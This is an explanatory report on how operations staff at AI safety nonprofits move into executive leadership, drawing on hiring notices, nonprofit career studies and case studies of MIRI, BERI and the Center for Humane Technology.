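# From Operations Roles to Executive Leadership in AI Safety Nonprofits

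## The jobs involved and what a chief executive does

AI safety nonprofits try to reduce large-scale risks from artificial intelligence, such as the misuse of powerful models and the loss of human control over them. Some do technical research. Others advise governments, train newcomers to the field or support the groups that do these things. Adjacent nonprofits share staff, funders or aims with them. For example, the Centre for Effective Altruism runs conferences for people who want to do as much good as they can, and the Center for Humane Technology campaigns against harmful design in consumer technology.

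Many people at AI safety nonprofits work in operations rather than research. They keep the accounts, run fellowships, hire researchers and manage the chief executive's calendar, and some have gone on to become chief executives themselves. How natural that step is depends on what the jobs involve, which differs between a nonprofit of five people and one of a hundred.

### Five kinds of job

Operations is the work that keeps an organization running: finance, hiring, legal compliance, offices, events and internal systems. An ordinary task is getting a new researcher a contract and a visa before their first day. *Operations management in high-impact organisations*, an early guide from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, is based largely on a 2017 survey and conversations with 12 people who had done the work. According to the guide, good operations staff build systems that free everyone else to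 do their own jobs. Its example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest safety nonprofits, whose researchers spent more than 95% of their working time on research.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field have written about hiring, divides operations into "hard" and "soft". Nonprofits can usually hire from outside the field for hard operations, such as finance and legal work. Soft operations, such as managing programs or talent, usually require what hiring managers call "context", meaning enough knowledge of AI safety and of an organization's reasoning to make decisions in its leaders' place.

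Program staff design and run fellowships, events, grants or research programs, but research is not their main work. One might spend a week deciding how to judge whether a summer fellowship has worked. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* also describes research managers, who plan projects, set goals and review papers. They don't need to know the research as deeply as the researchers do. At a funder, the programs are mostly grants. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, listed four levels of program staff in a 2026 hiring notice, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risks). A senior program associate, the lowest level, investigates whether a project deserves money. A senior program officer, the highest level, runs a whole program area or leads a small team.

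A chief of staff takes over parts of one leader's work. A typical task is drafting an announcement that will go out under the leader's name. Coefficient Giving wanted a chief of staff for the head of its AI governance team, to write first drafts, review the team's processes and run hiring rounds from the job description to the final recommendation. Some chiefs of staff can also make decisions for the leader. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research and advocacy group, used its *Chief of Staff* (2026) posting to seek someone who would control its president's calendar, run the weekly executive meeting and make decisions on the president's behalf when necessary. That person would also build systems to let the organization run without the president for two weeks or more.

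The chief operating officer (COO) is the executive in charge of internal management, usually second to the chief executive. COOs help make strategic decisions and then build the structures needed to carry them out, such as reporting lines, hiring processes and pay systems. A COO would ordinarily draw up salary bands for next year's hires but not run the payroll. According to 80,000 Hours, even small teams almost always leave payroll and taxes to other staff or outside consultants.

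The chief executive, usually called the CEO or executive director, is the most senior member of staff and answers to the board, which legally governs the nonprofit. A call with a foundation about renewing a grant is an ordinary part of the job.

### At five, forty and a hundred people

In a nonprofit of five, most of these jobs do not exist separately. The chief executive typically raises money and also writes papers or meets officials, and whoever runs the program also books the venue. A chief of staff would have little to take over. Operations may be all or half of one person's job, and a COO at this size does much of the operations work personally.

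Jobs on small teams can be surprisingly broad. In late 2025, SaferAI, a nonprofit in Paris and London, advertised for a *Chief Operating Officer* to run fundraising, hiring and operations, review its policy submissions and technical papers, and challenge the executive director's plans. That person would have the help of one operations associate and some outside accountants and service providers. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which handles administration for university research groups, advertised a senior operations job in 2026 that it said covered five or six roles at a larger organization.

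This stops working at some point before a nonprofit reaches forty people. 80,000 Hours places the change between five staff and thirty or more, when a team can no longer get by with few systems. FAR.AI, a technical research nonprofit, had already split the work at 14 staff, when it had a COO and was advertising for a *Business Operations Manager* (2024) under the COO to handle the day-to-day running. By the time it had more than 25 staff, it was advertising for a *Chief Operating Officer* to lead a team.

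In an organization of 40 people, the COO probably has several operations staff and perhaps a director of operations. An operations manager can specialize in one function, such as recruitment, whereas one in a team of five would do some of everything. Program staff work in small teams, each with its own manager, and the chief executive has enough meetings to share some with a chief of staff. Managing growth becomes a large part of the COO's job. 80,000 Hours knows of one safety nonprofit that plans to grow from about 40 to about 80 staff within a year, so someone there has to decide who will manage the roughly 40 new people.

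A hundred people is a lot for this field, whose organizations 80,000 Hours describes as mostly small to medium, so what happens at that size is less certain. Operations work is likely to go to specialists, such as an accountant, a recruiter and an IT specialist, many of whom need little knowledge of AI. Program staff are grouped into departments. The COO manages managers. Even at Constellation, a Berkeley research center that calls itself small, the person hired through the *Chief Operating Officer* posting was to start with a team of 10. A chief of staff spends much of the week coordinating departments, and the chief executive knows most of the staff's work only through other people's reports.

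In two recent surveys, one by 80,000 Hours and one by a grantmaker, safety organizations said senior management and operations jobs were the hardest to fill. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) also lists great chiefs of staff among the hires that employers struggle to find.

### The operations ladder and where it stops

People who stay in operations usually move through four jobs: associate, manager, director and chief operating officer (COO). An associate carries out tasks, such as paying invoices and answering the shared inbox. A manager looks after a whole function or the daily running of the office, and a director decides how operations as a whole should work and supervises the people doing it. Each promotion brings more oversight and less hands-on work, though the difference can be slight in a small team. Forethought, a research nonprofit,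 advertised for an *Operations Associate / Manager* who would be the second member of its operations team, joining a director of operations who had no one to supervise.

The step from director of operations to COO is harder to see from outside, but the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, described the differences in an early 2026 job advertisement. The vacancy was for a "Director of Operations / Chief Operating Officer", at $150,000 to $280,000 a year. Under either title, the new hire would lead the operations team, set budgets and forecast how long the money would last. A COO would also manage other teams or their directors, coordinate the executive team and advise the head of the organization, whose title is Director. The COO would run daily operations autonomously, leaving the Director free for "executive and strategy work".

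The most senior operations post is chief operating officer (COO). A COO can have run everything inside the organization without having held the Director's responsibilities, so becoming chief executive means taking on a different job. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2016, updated February 2026), a guide for would-be COOs from the nonprofit adviser Bridgespan, describes the post as "of course not the top job" and unsuitable for people who need to be center stage. Bridgespan also lists planning for the chief executive's succession among the reasons nonprofits create COO posts, so some boards have that move in mind from the start.

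The Cooperative AI Foundation's spring 2026 *Chief Executive Officer* posting shows what a chief executive does beyond the work of a chief operating officer (COO). The foundation is a British charity that funds and conducts research on how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people. Some of the listed duties would be familiar to any COO: managing an executive team, keeping the organization effective, and complying with charity law. The remaining duties fall into four groups.

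The chief executive sets direction, raises money, represents the organization to partners, officials and funders, and reports to the board on performance, finances and the main risks. At the foundation, setting direction could include revising the basic understanding of what "cooperative AI" means, which the trustees thought might have to change. The chief executive also had to broaden the foundation's funding, which began with a $15 million commitment from one donor. The foundation designed its selection process around these duties. Candidates would present their vision for the foundation to trustees, and the last stage was a meeting with the full board.

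Some of these duties can fall to other staff. SaferAI's COO was to be responsible for fundraising, which elsewhere is the chief executive's most pressing task, and LawAI's head of operations would prepare financial reports for the board. A chief executive can delegate any one of these duties, but accountability for all of them is much harder to delegate because the board has direct power over the chief executive. Under California's *Corporations Code section 5213*, for instance, a nonprofit's board chooses its officers and can remove them at any time, subject to their contracts and any different rules in the articles or bylaws.

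### Why titles mislead

Tracing careers through these organizations by job title leads to mistakes. Bridgespan counts as a COO any senior manager who is second in command or who oversees operations and administration. It lists about ten other titles for the same post, including deputy director, managing director, associate director, executive vice president and vice president of operations. The Center for AI Safety (2026) gave the last of these titles to Phil Lau, a former Google executive, in June 2026.

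BERI's deputy director holds a senior operations job and is expected from the start to become chief executive. The job in BERI's *Deputy Director* posting reports to the executive director, and a reader couldn't tell from the title alone that a succession is planned.

The title "managing director" is even less clear. It can mean a COO, as on Bridgespan's list. At Pour Demain Europe, a Brussels policy group that was planning in August 2026 to grow from five staff to more than ten, the managing director leads the organization's growth and deals with its board and funders, so the post is close to a chief executive's. Even there, the job depended on the candidate. Someone with deep expertise in AI policy would lead on strategy, while someone whose strength was management would leave that to the director of AI policy and concentrate on the team and its systems. At a large funder, the title can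 mean the head of one division, as with Open Philanthropy's *Managing Director, Global Catastrophic Risks*.

In California, the president of a nonprofit is its chief executive unless the articles or bylaws provide otherwise, but at safety nonprofits the two are often different people. When MIRI promoted its COO, Malo Bourgon, to chief executive in 2023, his predecessor, Nate Soares, became president and kept a central part in setting the institute's vision. In 2026 the Center for AI Safety created the post of president for Devin Kim, an engineer from the AI company xAI (*CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President*, 2026). Kim was to lead the research mission and organizational strategy, while Dan Hendrycks remained executive director. At Constellation, the COO reports to the president and helps "the President and CEO" with strategy, though it is unclear whether that phrase refers to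 one person or two.

Most American nonprofits call their chief executive the "executive director", but MIRI, unusually, reserves the word "director" for members of its board. Soares was executive director because he sat on the board, while Bourgon, who did not, became CEO with the same job.

"Chief of staff" has also shifted in meaning. Active Site, a nonprofit that studies how AI could change biological risks, used its *Chief of Staff* posting to seek its first chief of staff, who would build the organization's "operational backbone". That role is closer to a head of operations than to an aide who handles one leader's tasks.

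Who answers to the board is a more reliable guide to who runs a nonprofit than job titles are. The IRS, the US tax authority, takes roughly this approach. According to its *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*, a nonprofit that files Form 990, an annual return, must name a principal officer at the top of the form. This is the person, whatever their title, with ultimate responsibility for carrying out the governing body's decisions, or for supervising the organization's management, administration or operation.

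## How often nonprofit chief executives come from operations

None of the main studies of nonprofit executives' careers reports how many came from operations. Researchers have instead sorted executives by sector, by degree, by whether they planned their advancement and by whether they had held a senior post before. Without that figure, it is hard to judge whether a few COOs becoming chief executives is unusual. It would be if 5% of nonprofit leaders came from operations, but not if 40% did. The available numbers narrow the range of plausible figures a little.

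### What executives did before

The most useful figures come from *Promising Pathways* (Kuenzi and Stewart, 2021), which studied the heads of American membership associations, such as professional societies. The researchers drew 295 associations with revenue of at least $100,000 from tax records and sent each chief executive a survey about every job they had held. 120 replied, and the researchers filled in what they could about the others from LinkedIn, staff pages and news reports, ending with 185 careers.

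Of those 185 executives, 113 (61.1%) had been "second in command" at some point. The label is misleading, since Kuenzi and Stewart gave it to anyone who had held a senior-level position. A former head of communications would count, as would a former COO. At most 61% of the sample had therefore held a senior operations job, and the share could be far lower.

The executives took an average of 20.8 years to get from their first job to their current one, and having held such a post didn't shorten that time. After adjustment for age, education and other factors, those with senior experience took about 1.2 years longer than the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Graduate degrees, management degrees and professional certificates made no clear difference either. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because Kuenzi and Stewart knew the ages of only 85 of the 185 people, so the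 analysis may rest on less than half the sample.

A career spent entirely in nonprofits was associated with a faster rise. The 49 executives with such careers reached their posts in about 15 years, roughly seven years sooner than most of the others. Kuenzi and Stewart suggest that boards may read a nonprofit-only career as a sign of commitment. The gap may also reflect how the study measured time. It counted from a person's first job of any kind, so someone who spent a decade in business before joining a nonprofit would appear to have risen slowly even if they were then promoted quickly. The comparison also didn't adjust for age. Of the 185 executives, 43 had no earlier nonprofit experience and had come entirely from business, government or both.

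The study's biggest gap, which Kuenzi and Stewart acknowledge, is that it includes only people who got the job. If boards routinely turned down COOs in favor of other candidates, these data would not show it. Finding out whether operations experience helps or hurts would also require data on the applicants who were rejected.

Earlier research gives a better idea of what boards seem to value. In *Street Credentials and Management Backgrounds*, Suárez (2010) examined the professional backgrounds of nonprofit leaders and found that some had management credentials and experience, but many had advanced on "substantive experience alone", meaning work on the cause itself. He sorted leaders into four ideal types based on how much nonprofit experience and management background they had, as Mook explains in *Evaluating the Effects of Credentialing vs. Not Credentialing*.

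A nonprofit COO could score high on both of Suárez's scales, but the scales don't show whether someone spent a long nonprofit career working on the cause itself or on administrative work such as accounting. In AI safety, the closest equivalent of substantive experience is research or policy work. If the boards of safety nonprofits share the preference Suárez found, operations staff start at a disadvantage, although they also learn a good deal about the cause from years inside a small organization.

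Norris-Tirrell, Rinella and Pham (2018) grouped executives' career histories from LinkedIn. Kuenzi and Stewart cite their work, along with Suárez's, as evidence that nonprofit careers follow a distinct pattern, in which expertise in the mission and time in the sector count heavily. But people write their own LinkedIn profiles, and it is hard to tell from a title such as "deputy director" what work its holder did. In *The Nonprofit Career Ladder*, Stewart and Kuenzi (2018) traced careers in more detail, recording year by year the education or employment of a national random sample of health and human service executives. They too focused more on sectors, credentials and patterns of movement than on whether someone had run operations.

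Interviews can show something that job titles can't, which is whether the executives were aiming for the top. Einolf (2022), in *The career paths of executive directors*, interviewed 41 heads of human services nonprofits. They all worked in Chicago, as he explains in The Conversation, and ran organizations with budgets between $100,000 and $15 million. He sorted them into four types:

- Risers, of whom there were 20, worked their way up without having planned to run anything.
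- Founders (10) started their own nonprofit.
- Planners (5) decided years ahead that they wanted the job and filled the gaps in their experience, for instance in finance or human resources.
- Fillers (3) had been board members or volunteers and stepped in when the post fell vacant.

These add up to 38, and Einolf's article does not account for the other three. The overall pattern would be the same however they were assigned. About half of these executives had come up through the ranks, often because colleagues pushed them to apply, and few had deliberately planned their path.

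That could equally describe a capable operations manager or a capable social worker whom a board eventually asks to take over, and Einolf did not divide the risers by type of work. He also found that executives of all four types recalled feeling about equally prepared when they took the job, but nobody checked their recollections against how well they did.

Most people who become nonprofit chief executives have never been one before. Only 30% of the executives Kuenzi and Stewart studied had previously run a nonprofit, and Stewart (2016) notes that most nonprofit executives hold the position only once in their careers. *First-Time CEOs Are on the Rise*, an article from the executive search firm Sterling Martin, cites a report by the trade publication CEO Update on 115 association chief executives placed between October 2024 and September 2025, 66% of whom were new to the top job. Boards therefore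 usually have to judge candidates on other kinds of work, so a COO who has never been a chief executive is not at an unusual disadvantage.

### Promotion from inside

Operations staff probably have their best chance of becoming chief executive where they already work. The board knows them, and they have the "context" that hiring managers in AI safety find so hard to recruit. Their chances therefore depend a lot on how often nonprofits promote from within.

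Nonprofit chief executives don't seem to come from operations often. *The Nonprofit Leadership Development Deficit* (Kramer and Landles-Cobb, 2015) reports that organizations filled only 30% of senior roles by internal promotion in the previous two years, based on a Bridgespan survey of 438 senior nonprofit executives. An earlier Bridgespan survey of more than 430 organizations found 25%. Kramer and Landles-Cobb put the nonprofit rate at about half that of companies, which the news site HR Dive gives as 60%.

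The 30% promotion rate covers chief executives and every head of a function who reports to the chief executive or COO, such as finance directors and heads of fundraising. The rate for chief executives alone could be higher or lower. Larger nonprofits promoted no more often than small ones, which is surprising, since they have more people to choose from. Kramer and Landles-Cobb blame a failure to train and mentor staff, who then leave to advance their careers.

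*How COOs Keep Their Nonprofits Running Smoothly* (Nayak, Ross and colleagues, 2026) reports on Bridgespan's mid-2025 survey of 165 nonprofit COOs, mostly in the United States. The respondents were split evenly between inside and outside hires, though organizations with more than $10 million in annual revenue were somewhat more likely to have hired from outside. This doesn't show that inside promotion has risen from 30% to 50% since 2015, because the two surveys covered different posts and counted differently. The earlier survey counted roles filled within two years, while the 2025 survey counted people now in the job, however long ago they got it.

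Foundations, the closest comparison for AI safety funders, have hired chief executives from outside even more often. *Philanthropic Paths*, by Chandler, Quay and Martinez, describes a Council on Foundations study of 440 foundation chief executives hired between 2004 and 2008. More than three in four came from outside the foundation, and the share rose from 73% to 85% over the period. In their previous job, about 40% had been chief executives, about a quarter had been vice presidents, and one in five had been directors, managers or grant program staff.

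Chandler and colleagues also interviewed 43 people of color working in foundations. Eighteen were chief executives or vice presidents who had previously held a more junior foundation job. Fourteen of those 18 had started as program officers or lower, including five in program support. People can therefore rise a long way from a program job, but 14 in 18 can't be used as a rate because the interviewers chose their subjects partly for variety in how they had reached their posts.

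| Posts | Period | Share filled from inside | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior nonprofit roles, including chief executives | About 2013 to 2015 | 30% | Kramer and Landles-Cobb |
| Nonprofit COOs | In post in mid-2025 | About 50% | Nayak and colleagues |
| Foundation chief executives | 2004 to 2008 | Under 25% | Chandler and colleagues |
| Chief executives of S&P 1500 companies | Hired in 2025 | 60% | Spencer Stuart |

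The last row comes from the executive search firm Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (2026), which covers 168 new chief executives at large, medium and small American listed companies. Its figure roughly matches the older figure for companies. Fortune's *For CEOs, the path to the top is still internal* gives a similar result, reporting that between 56% and 62% of appointments across all senior executive posts in four major sectors were internal.

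The insider rate at companies depends heavily on size. Insiders took 73% of the top jobs at the biggest companies and 50% at the smallest, and even the smallest companies in the index are far larger than a safety nonprofit with 40 staff. Spencer Stuart also defines insiders broadly, counting former executives and people who joined from elsewhere up to 18 months before their promotion. Some of the gap between companies and nonprofits may therefore reflect company size and the definition of an insider.

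### Chief operating officers as candidates

In companies, COO is the most common job to hold just before becoming chief executive. Of the S&P 1500 chief executives appointed in 2025, 48% had been COOs or presidents, up from 40% in 2024, according to Spencer Stuart. Another 30% had run a division, and 9% had been chief financial officers.

The 48% may not apply to nonprofits, because company COOs have often had quite different careers. Umoh (2026), in *The hottest job below CEO comes with 4 distinct career tracks*, lists their usual backgrounds as running a division, managing supply chains, finance, and technology. A division head has already been responsible for a budget, a staff and results, much like a chief executive on a smaller scale. Few people who have spent their careers on a nonprofit's hiring, offices and compliance have had that responsibility. Companies also sometimes give the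 COO title to someone they have already picked as the next chief executive, as a "finishing" role that exposes that person to more of the business.

No comparable figure exists for nonprofits, but a mid-2025 Bridgespan survey asked COOs about their ambitions. In it, 39% of COOs said they saw themselves as future nonprofit chief executives, and about as many did not. Of all respondents, 59% expected to be in the same job in two years.

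The 39% measures what people hope for, and nobody has followed the respondents to see who becomes chief executive. It also comes from COOs who chose to answer a survey about being a COO. Still, it limits how far the "natural successor" idea applies, since a large share of COOs do not want the top job.

According to a 2026 note added to Bridgespan's *From Second in Command to Chief Executive* (2016), over a third of COOs who wanted to become chief executive said they spent more time on work outside the organization than inside it, against 25% of those who weren't interested. Outside work may make COOs want the top job, or those who want it may seek out donors and partners. Most COOs get little practice at raising money. Nayak and colleagues found that fewer than a third were responsible for fundraising, and the same was true of managing the board.

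### A hand count of fifteen safety nonprofits

These studies cover associations, social services, foundations and large companies. None covers AI safety nonprofits separately. Most of those are young, and many still have a founder in charge. A simple count gives a rough idea of how AI safety nonprofits compare.

The table lists fifteen safety nonprofits and who led each in mid-2025. It classifies leaders by the kind of work that took up most of their careers before they founded the organization or took its top job, counting doctoral research as research. The classifications are based on general knowledge of these people's careers, not a systematic check of staff pages, and some of the organizations may have changed leaders since.

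| Organization | Leader in mid-2025 | Main earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (forecasts of AI progress) | Daniel Kokotajlo | Research |
| BlueDot Impact (courses on AI safety) | Dewi Erwan | Program |
| Center for AI Safety (research and advocacy) | Dan Hendrycks | Research |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience (British policy advice) | Angus Mercer | Policy |
| ControlAI (campaigns for regulation) | Andrea Miotti | Policy |
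| FAR.AI (technical research) | Adam Gleave | Research |
| Future of Life Institute (advocacy and grants) | Anthony Aguirre | Research |
| GovAI (research on AI governance) | Ben Garfinkel | Research |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Malo Bourgon | Operations |
| MATS (research fellowships) | Ryan Kidd, co-executive director | Unclear |
| METR (tests of AI models' abilities) | Beth Barnes | Research |
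| Palisade Research (studies of dangerous AI behavior) | Jeffrey Ladish | Other: information security |
| Redwood Research (technical research) | Buck Shlegeris | Research |
| The Future Society (AI policy) | Nicolas Moës | Policy |
| Transluce (tools for understanding AI models) | Jacob Steinhardt | Research |

Eight of the fifteen came from research, three from policy, and one each from operations, program work and information security. The background of the remaining one is unclear.

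Kidd is the unclear case, because he trained as a physicist but his work in AI safety has mostly been running a program. Three others are debatable. Kokotajlo's earlier work at OpenAI was on forecasting and governance, which could count as policy. Garfinkel's research was about policy, and Shlegeris had been a software engineer as well as a researcher. Reclassifying any of these three would change the balance between research and policy or engineering, but none would move into operations.

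One in fifteen is about 7%, but with so few organizations that figure is very imprecise. Even if the fifteen were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 32%. They are not a random sample, because they are relatively well known, many of them for their research, so the list probably contains too many researchers. A list with more training programs and support organizations might well include more leaders from operations and program work.

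The high share of founders affects the result more than any of this. At least 11 of the 15 leaders had founded or co-founded their organizations, compared with 10 of the 41 in Einolf's Chicago sample. No board chose between a founder and a COO, so we can learn from these cases who starts safety nonprofits, but very little about whom boards choose to run them.

Only three of the leaders had clearly taken over an organization that other people had started: Bourgon at MIRI, Garfinkel at GovAI and Moës at The Future Society. All three were already on staff. Bourgon came from operations, Garfinkel from research and Moës from policy. Three cases are far too few to estimate a rate, but only these cases resemble the choice a board faces when a founder leaves.

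## Promotion from operations within one organization

Malo Bourgon, the only one of those fifteen leaders who came from operations, had worked at MIRI for eleven years when he became its chief executive in 2023. By then he had been doing much of the job for some time. In promotions like his, someone in operations takes over tasks from a superior, gradually comes to run the organization in practice, and only later gets the title.

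### Eating the boss's job

While he was still COO, Bourgon described the early part of this process in 80,000 Hours' *Operations management*, saying that people at MIRI were "always trying to 'eat' our superior's job". He took over whatever work he could from Nate Soares, then executive director, while the office manager tried to take over all of Bourgon's. He recommended that people with operations skills start in entry-level jobs and build up from there.

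80,000 Hours later generalized this, writing that great junior operations staff can often "eat their boss's job". That is a stronger claim than the original, because Bourgon was describing what he and his colleagues were trying to do, and he had not yet finished taking over Soares's job. 80,000 Hours also wants more people to go into operations, so it has a reason to pick encouraging examples.

Operations staff in a small organization can usually take on more responsibility, because a lot of the work belongs to nobody. Morgan Davis of Coefficient Giving told 80,000 Hours that a good operations person keeps looking for problems that "affect everyone but no one owns", from finance to the state of the office, and takes charge of them. People who do this often end up expanding the operations job itself. Tara Mac Aulay, who joined the Centre for Effective Altruism as head of operations, said on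 the 80,000 Hours podcast that people don't need permission to do things outside their job description.

The superior also has to be willing to hand over the work, which depends on trust. Suppose an executive director spends two days a month on budget reports, and the operations manager offers to draft them. After six months of accurate drafts, the director stops checking them. Soon the director asks the manager whether the nonprofit can afford another researcher, so the manager is now helping to decide strategy. Carrick Flynn, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a now-closed research institute at Oxford, thought reliability might be the most important trait in operations because a task he had to check back on still took up part of his attention.

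Colleagues can pass tasks to each other without asking anyone, but only the board can grant the chief executive's authority. Someone can therefore do most of a chief executive's work for years without the board ever considering them for the post.

According to 80,000 Hours, operations staff have sometimes risen quickly because their organizations were growing, good managers were scarce, and operations work let them learn how everything worked and get to know everyone. Mac Aulay, for example, became chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a post others have held since. Flynn joined the Future of Humanity Institute as an office manager on a three-week contract and became assistant director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, managing research. He warned that his path was probably not typical, because he already had a strong CV.

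Two of the other examples involved a change of employer. Kyle Scott went from personal assistant at the Future of Humanity Institute to manager at BERI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has a PhD, went from project manager at the same institute to executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. All of these people advanced, so estimating the odds would also require knowing how many operations staff did not.

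### Malo Bourgon at MIRI

Bourgon joined MIRI as a program management analyst in 2012, shortly after a master's degree in engineering at the University of Guelph in Ontario. He had been interested in climate change, and during the degree he worked on a way to detect inefficient electric motors.

The job turned out to be very broad. In a 2016 post for MIRI, Soares wrote that Bourgon had put together nearly every system and piece of software the institute used, either alone or with Alex Vermeer, a friend from Guelph. Bourgon also coordinated the first research workshops, set up the process for recruiting researchers, and worked out how to handle immigration, which let MIRI hire from overseas. Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director before Soares, supplied the vision and the plans, and Bourgon was largely responsible for carrying them out.

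Some of this work was already close to a chief executive's. In 2014 Bourgon devised and led MIRI's strategy for SV Gives, a 24-hour fundraising drive. MIRI received $171,575 in donations and prizes, at least $61,330 of it from outside its usual pool of donors. Most nonprofit COOs get little practice at raising money, but Bourgon had some before he became one. By early 2016 he was also representing the institute in meetings with philanthropic organizations, government agencies and AI companies.

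MIRI (2016) announced on March 30 that Bourgon would become COO and second in command. He took over the operations team, events, finances and internal systems, and began helping Soares with strategy and outreach. Soares expected the change to give him more time for strategy, recruiting, fundraising and research. A post congratulating a colleague will tend to leave out what went badly, but the detailed list of tasks shows how much of the institute's work Bourgon already handled.

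Bourgon then spent seven years as COO. He handled much of the daily running of the institute while Soares concentrated on research and high-level strategy. By his own account, Bourgon gradually took on more of the work that a chief executive does elsewhere. During the COVID pandemic, he acquired a rural residence for staff who wanted to leave the cities and got it running smoothly.

Bourgon began a trial in MIRI's top job in February 2023, and MIRI made the change official in June. The trial was a simple precaution, since Soares could have taken the job back without much disruption if it had gone badly.

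MIRI said it made the change because the new titles would better reflect "long-standing realities" and because Bourgon was taking on "a lot more decision-making authority". Bourgon was probably already doing most of the work but without the final say, which would explain how the titles could reflect an existing situation even though Bourgon's authority was growing.

Soares called the change "in large part an enshrinement of the status quo", but he also thought Bourgon was better placed than he was to use the social and political possibilities that growing public awareness of AI had opened up. Morale had been low in recent years, and he had seen few hopeful paths before these possibilities emerged. MIRI was shifting its focus away from technical research at the same time.

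One reader asked why, if morale was low, MIRI would want to enshrine the status quo. Bourgon replied that Soares had still been in charge and so had greatly influenced the institute's culture. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had lost hope in the research directions they had favored, and they showed their despair openly. Bourgon thought such despair from both the chief executive and the founder was hard on an organization. He considered himself stronger in some parts of management and in leading people, and he hoped to raise morale.

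The promotion was partly a bet that Bourgon could raise morale and take advantage of a political opening, as he and Soares hoped he would under the new arrangement. His eleven years of work on visas, workshops and software had shown that he could build systems and get things done, but were weaker evidence of these other abilities.

### Who decides what at MIRI

Bourgon got the top staff job without full authority over MIRI's direction. Soares, now president, remained on the board, which Bourgon did not join. Yudkowsky, already a board member, became chair because MIRI wanted the title to reflect the large weight his views already carried. The previous chair, Edwin Evans, stayed on as a member.

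This left Bourgon answering to a board that was chaired by the co-founder and included his predecessor. In many organizations that would cause trouble, since a new chief executive who wants to undo an old decision may have to persuade the person who made it. It was probably less of a problem at MIRI, because the three men had worked together for years and Soares had publicly backed the change.

Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon disagreed, however, about which technical research was most promising. The board took the unusual step of giving each of them a budget to fund different research, in addition to what MIRI funded as an organization. Bourgon, a chief executive from operations, could therefore choose some technical projects himself but could not impose his judgment on the other two, and nobody had to settle the disagreement. An institute with less money might not be able to afford separate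 budgets and would have to decide whose judgment came first.

| Person | Post before the change | Post from 2023 | Main responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malo Bourgon | COO | Chief executive | Running and steering the institute |
| Nate Soares | Executive director and board member | President and board member | Vision and strategy |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Senior research fellow and board member | Board chair, still a research fellow | Strategic direction, through the board |
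| Alex Vermeer | Head of the operations team in practice | COO | Operations |
| Jimmy Rintjema | Business operations | Chief financial officer | Finance and human resources |

Like Bourgon, Vermeer and Rintjema (the last two rows) each got a title for work he was largely doing already. Vermeer, another Guelph engineer, joined MIRI in 2012 and had run the operations team for some time before he became COO. Rintjema had worked for MIRI since 2015 and had gradually taken over more of its finances and human resources.

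MIRI hired people from outside the organization to manage its main areas of work. Lisa Thiergart, who had worked in machine learning labs and startups, managed research, and Gretta Duleba, a former engineering manager at Google, managed communications. A chief executive without a research career could rely on Thiergart to manage researchers day to day. Thiergart founded MIRI's technical governance team in February 2024, and MIRI now lists her as its former research lead.

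MIRI's top leadership structure was still in place in May 2026, when its *Team* page listed Bourgon as chief executive, Soares as president, Vermeer as COO and Rintjema as chief financial officer. Bourgon was still chief executive in August 2026, according to MIRI's *Malo Bourgon* page. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Malo Bourgon* page also lists him on the executive committee of a project on AI and nuclear command systems. MIRI may have since changed the separate research budgets, which it described in 2023 as its current practice.

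### A planned succession at BERI

Bourgon took over at MIRI gradually and without any public promise of the top job, whereas BERI has promised the job in advance. Operations staff can also reach the top more easily at BERI, because it provides operations services to research groups. A career in operations therefore counts as experience of the cause itself, which it usually would not at a research institute.

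Sawyer Bernath, BERI's executive director from 2019 to 2024, has a physics degree but started as an assembler at Modular Robotics, a small toy maker in Colorado. In *All posts by Sawyer Bernath*, on the company's blog, he recalled running the circuit board assembly line and then becoming co-head of production, all within about four years. He later managed production at an optics manufacturer. After BERI's founder, the researcher Andrew Critch, withdrew from running the organization, Bernath took over a job that required far more management than research.

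In July 2022 Bernath advertised for a deputy in *BERI is hiring a Deputy Director*. The deputy would be BERI's first "core" hire since he joined three years earlier. Everyone hired in between worked inside a particular research group and had no part in running BERI. He wanted an early- or mid-career person with some operations experience who would contribute substantially to strategy.

Elizabeth Cooper took the job. In *BERI is Hiring*, written after 18 months as deputy director, she described almost daily check-ins with the executive director, strategic planning, and preparation for board meetings. She had a strong background in finance and took on much more of the accounting than planned. She also held a visiting post at Cambridge from March 2024 to February 2025, where she was to work with managers on fundraising and building the field, according to CSER's *Elizabeth Cooper* page.

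Cooper later succeeded Bernath, and her forum profile, elizabethcooper, gave her title as executive director in July 2026. By then BERI was supporting more than 115 collaborations in 15 countries. After running BERI for five years, Bernath became operations director at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. He also sits on the board of FAR.AI, whose page on *Sawyer Bernath* lists both posts. His career shows that people can also move from executive leadership back to operations.

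In 2026 BERI advertised for its next deputy, with a salary of $110,000 to $150,000 a year. The deputy would be Cooper's "operational right hand and long-term successor" and should be "capable of running BERI independently within 1 to 2 years". BERI asked for at least four years of experience in operations or management, and listed which skills it expected from the start and which it would teach.

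A succession post has advantages over waiting to see who rises. It attracts people who want to lead, whereas many COOs don't, and it gives the deputy practice in a chief executive's work. BERI's deputy reports to the board every quarter and builds relationships with donors, so the board can see how its likely next chief executive handles both before it has to decide.

The weak point is that BERI set a period in which the deputy should become able to run the organization, but no date for Cooper to leave. A deputy could be ready after two years and still be waiting after five. The board would also have to appoint the deputy when Cooper left, and it could change its mind.

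### From COO to executive director at the Center for Humane Technology

In February 2026, Julie Guirado moved from COO to executive director at the Center for Humane Technology. She came to the center with management experience rather than rising through its junior ranks. According to its *Julie Guirado* page, she studied at the French business school ESSEC, then studied organizational psychology at Harvard, and led finance and operations teams at nonprofits and businesses before joining.

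Her work as COO extended well beyond internal management to planning, communications and the organization's growth, and she helped connect the center's public messages to its policy work and litigation. This probably made her a stronger candidate than a COO who had only looked after finance and hiring, but it also makes her a less pure example of promotion from operations.

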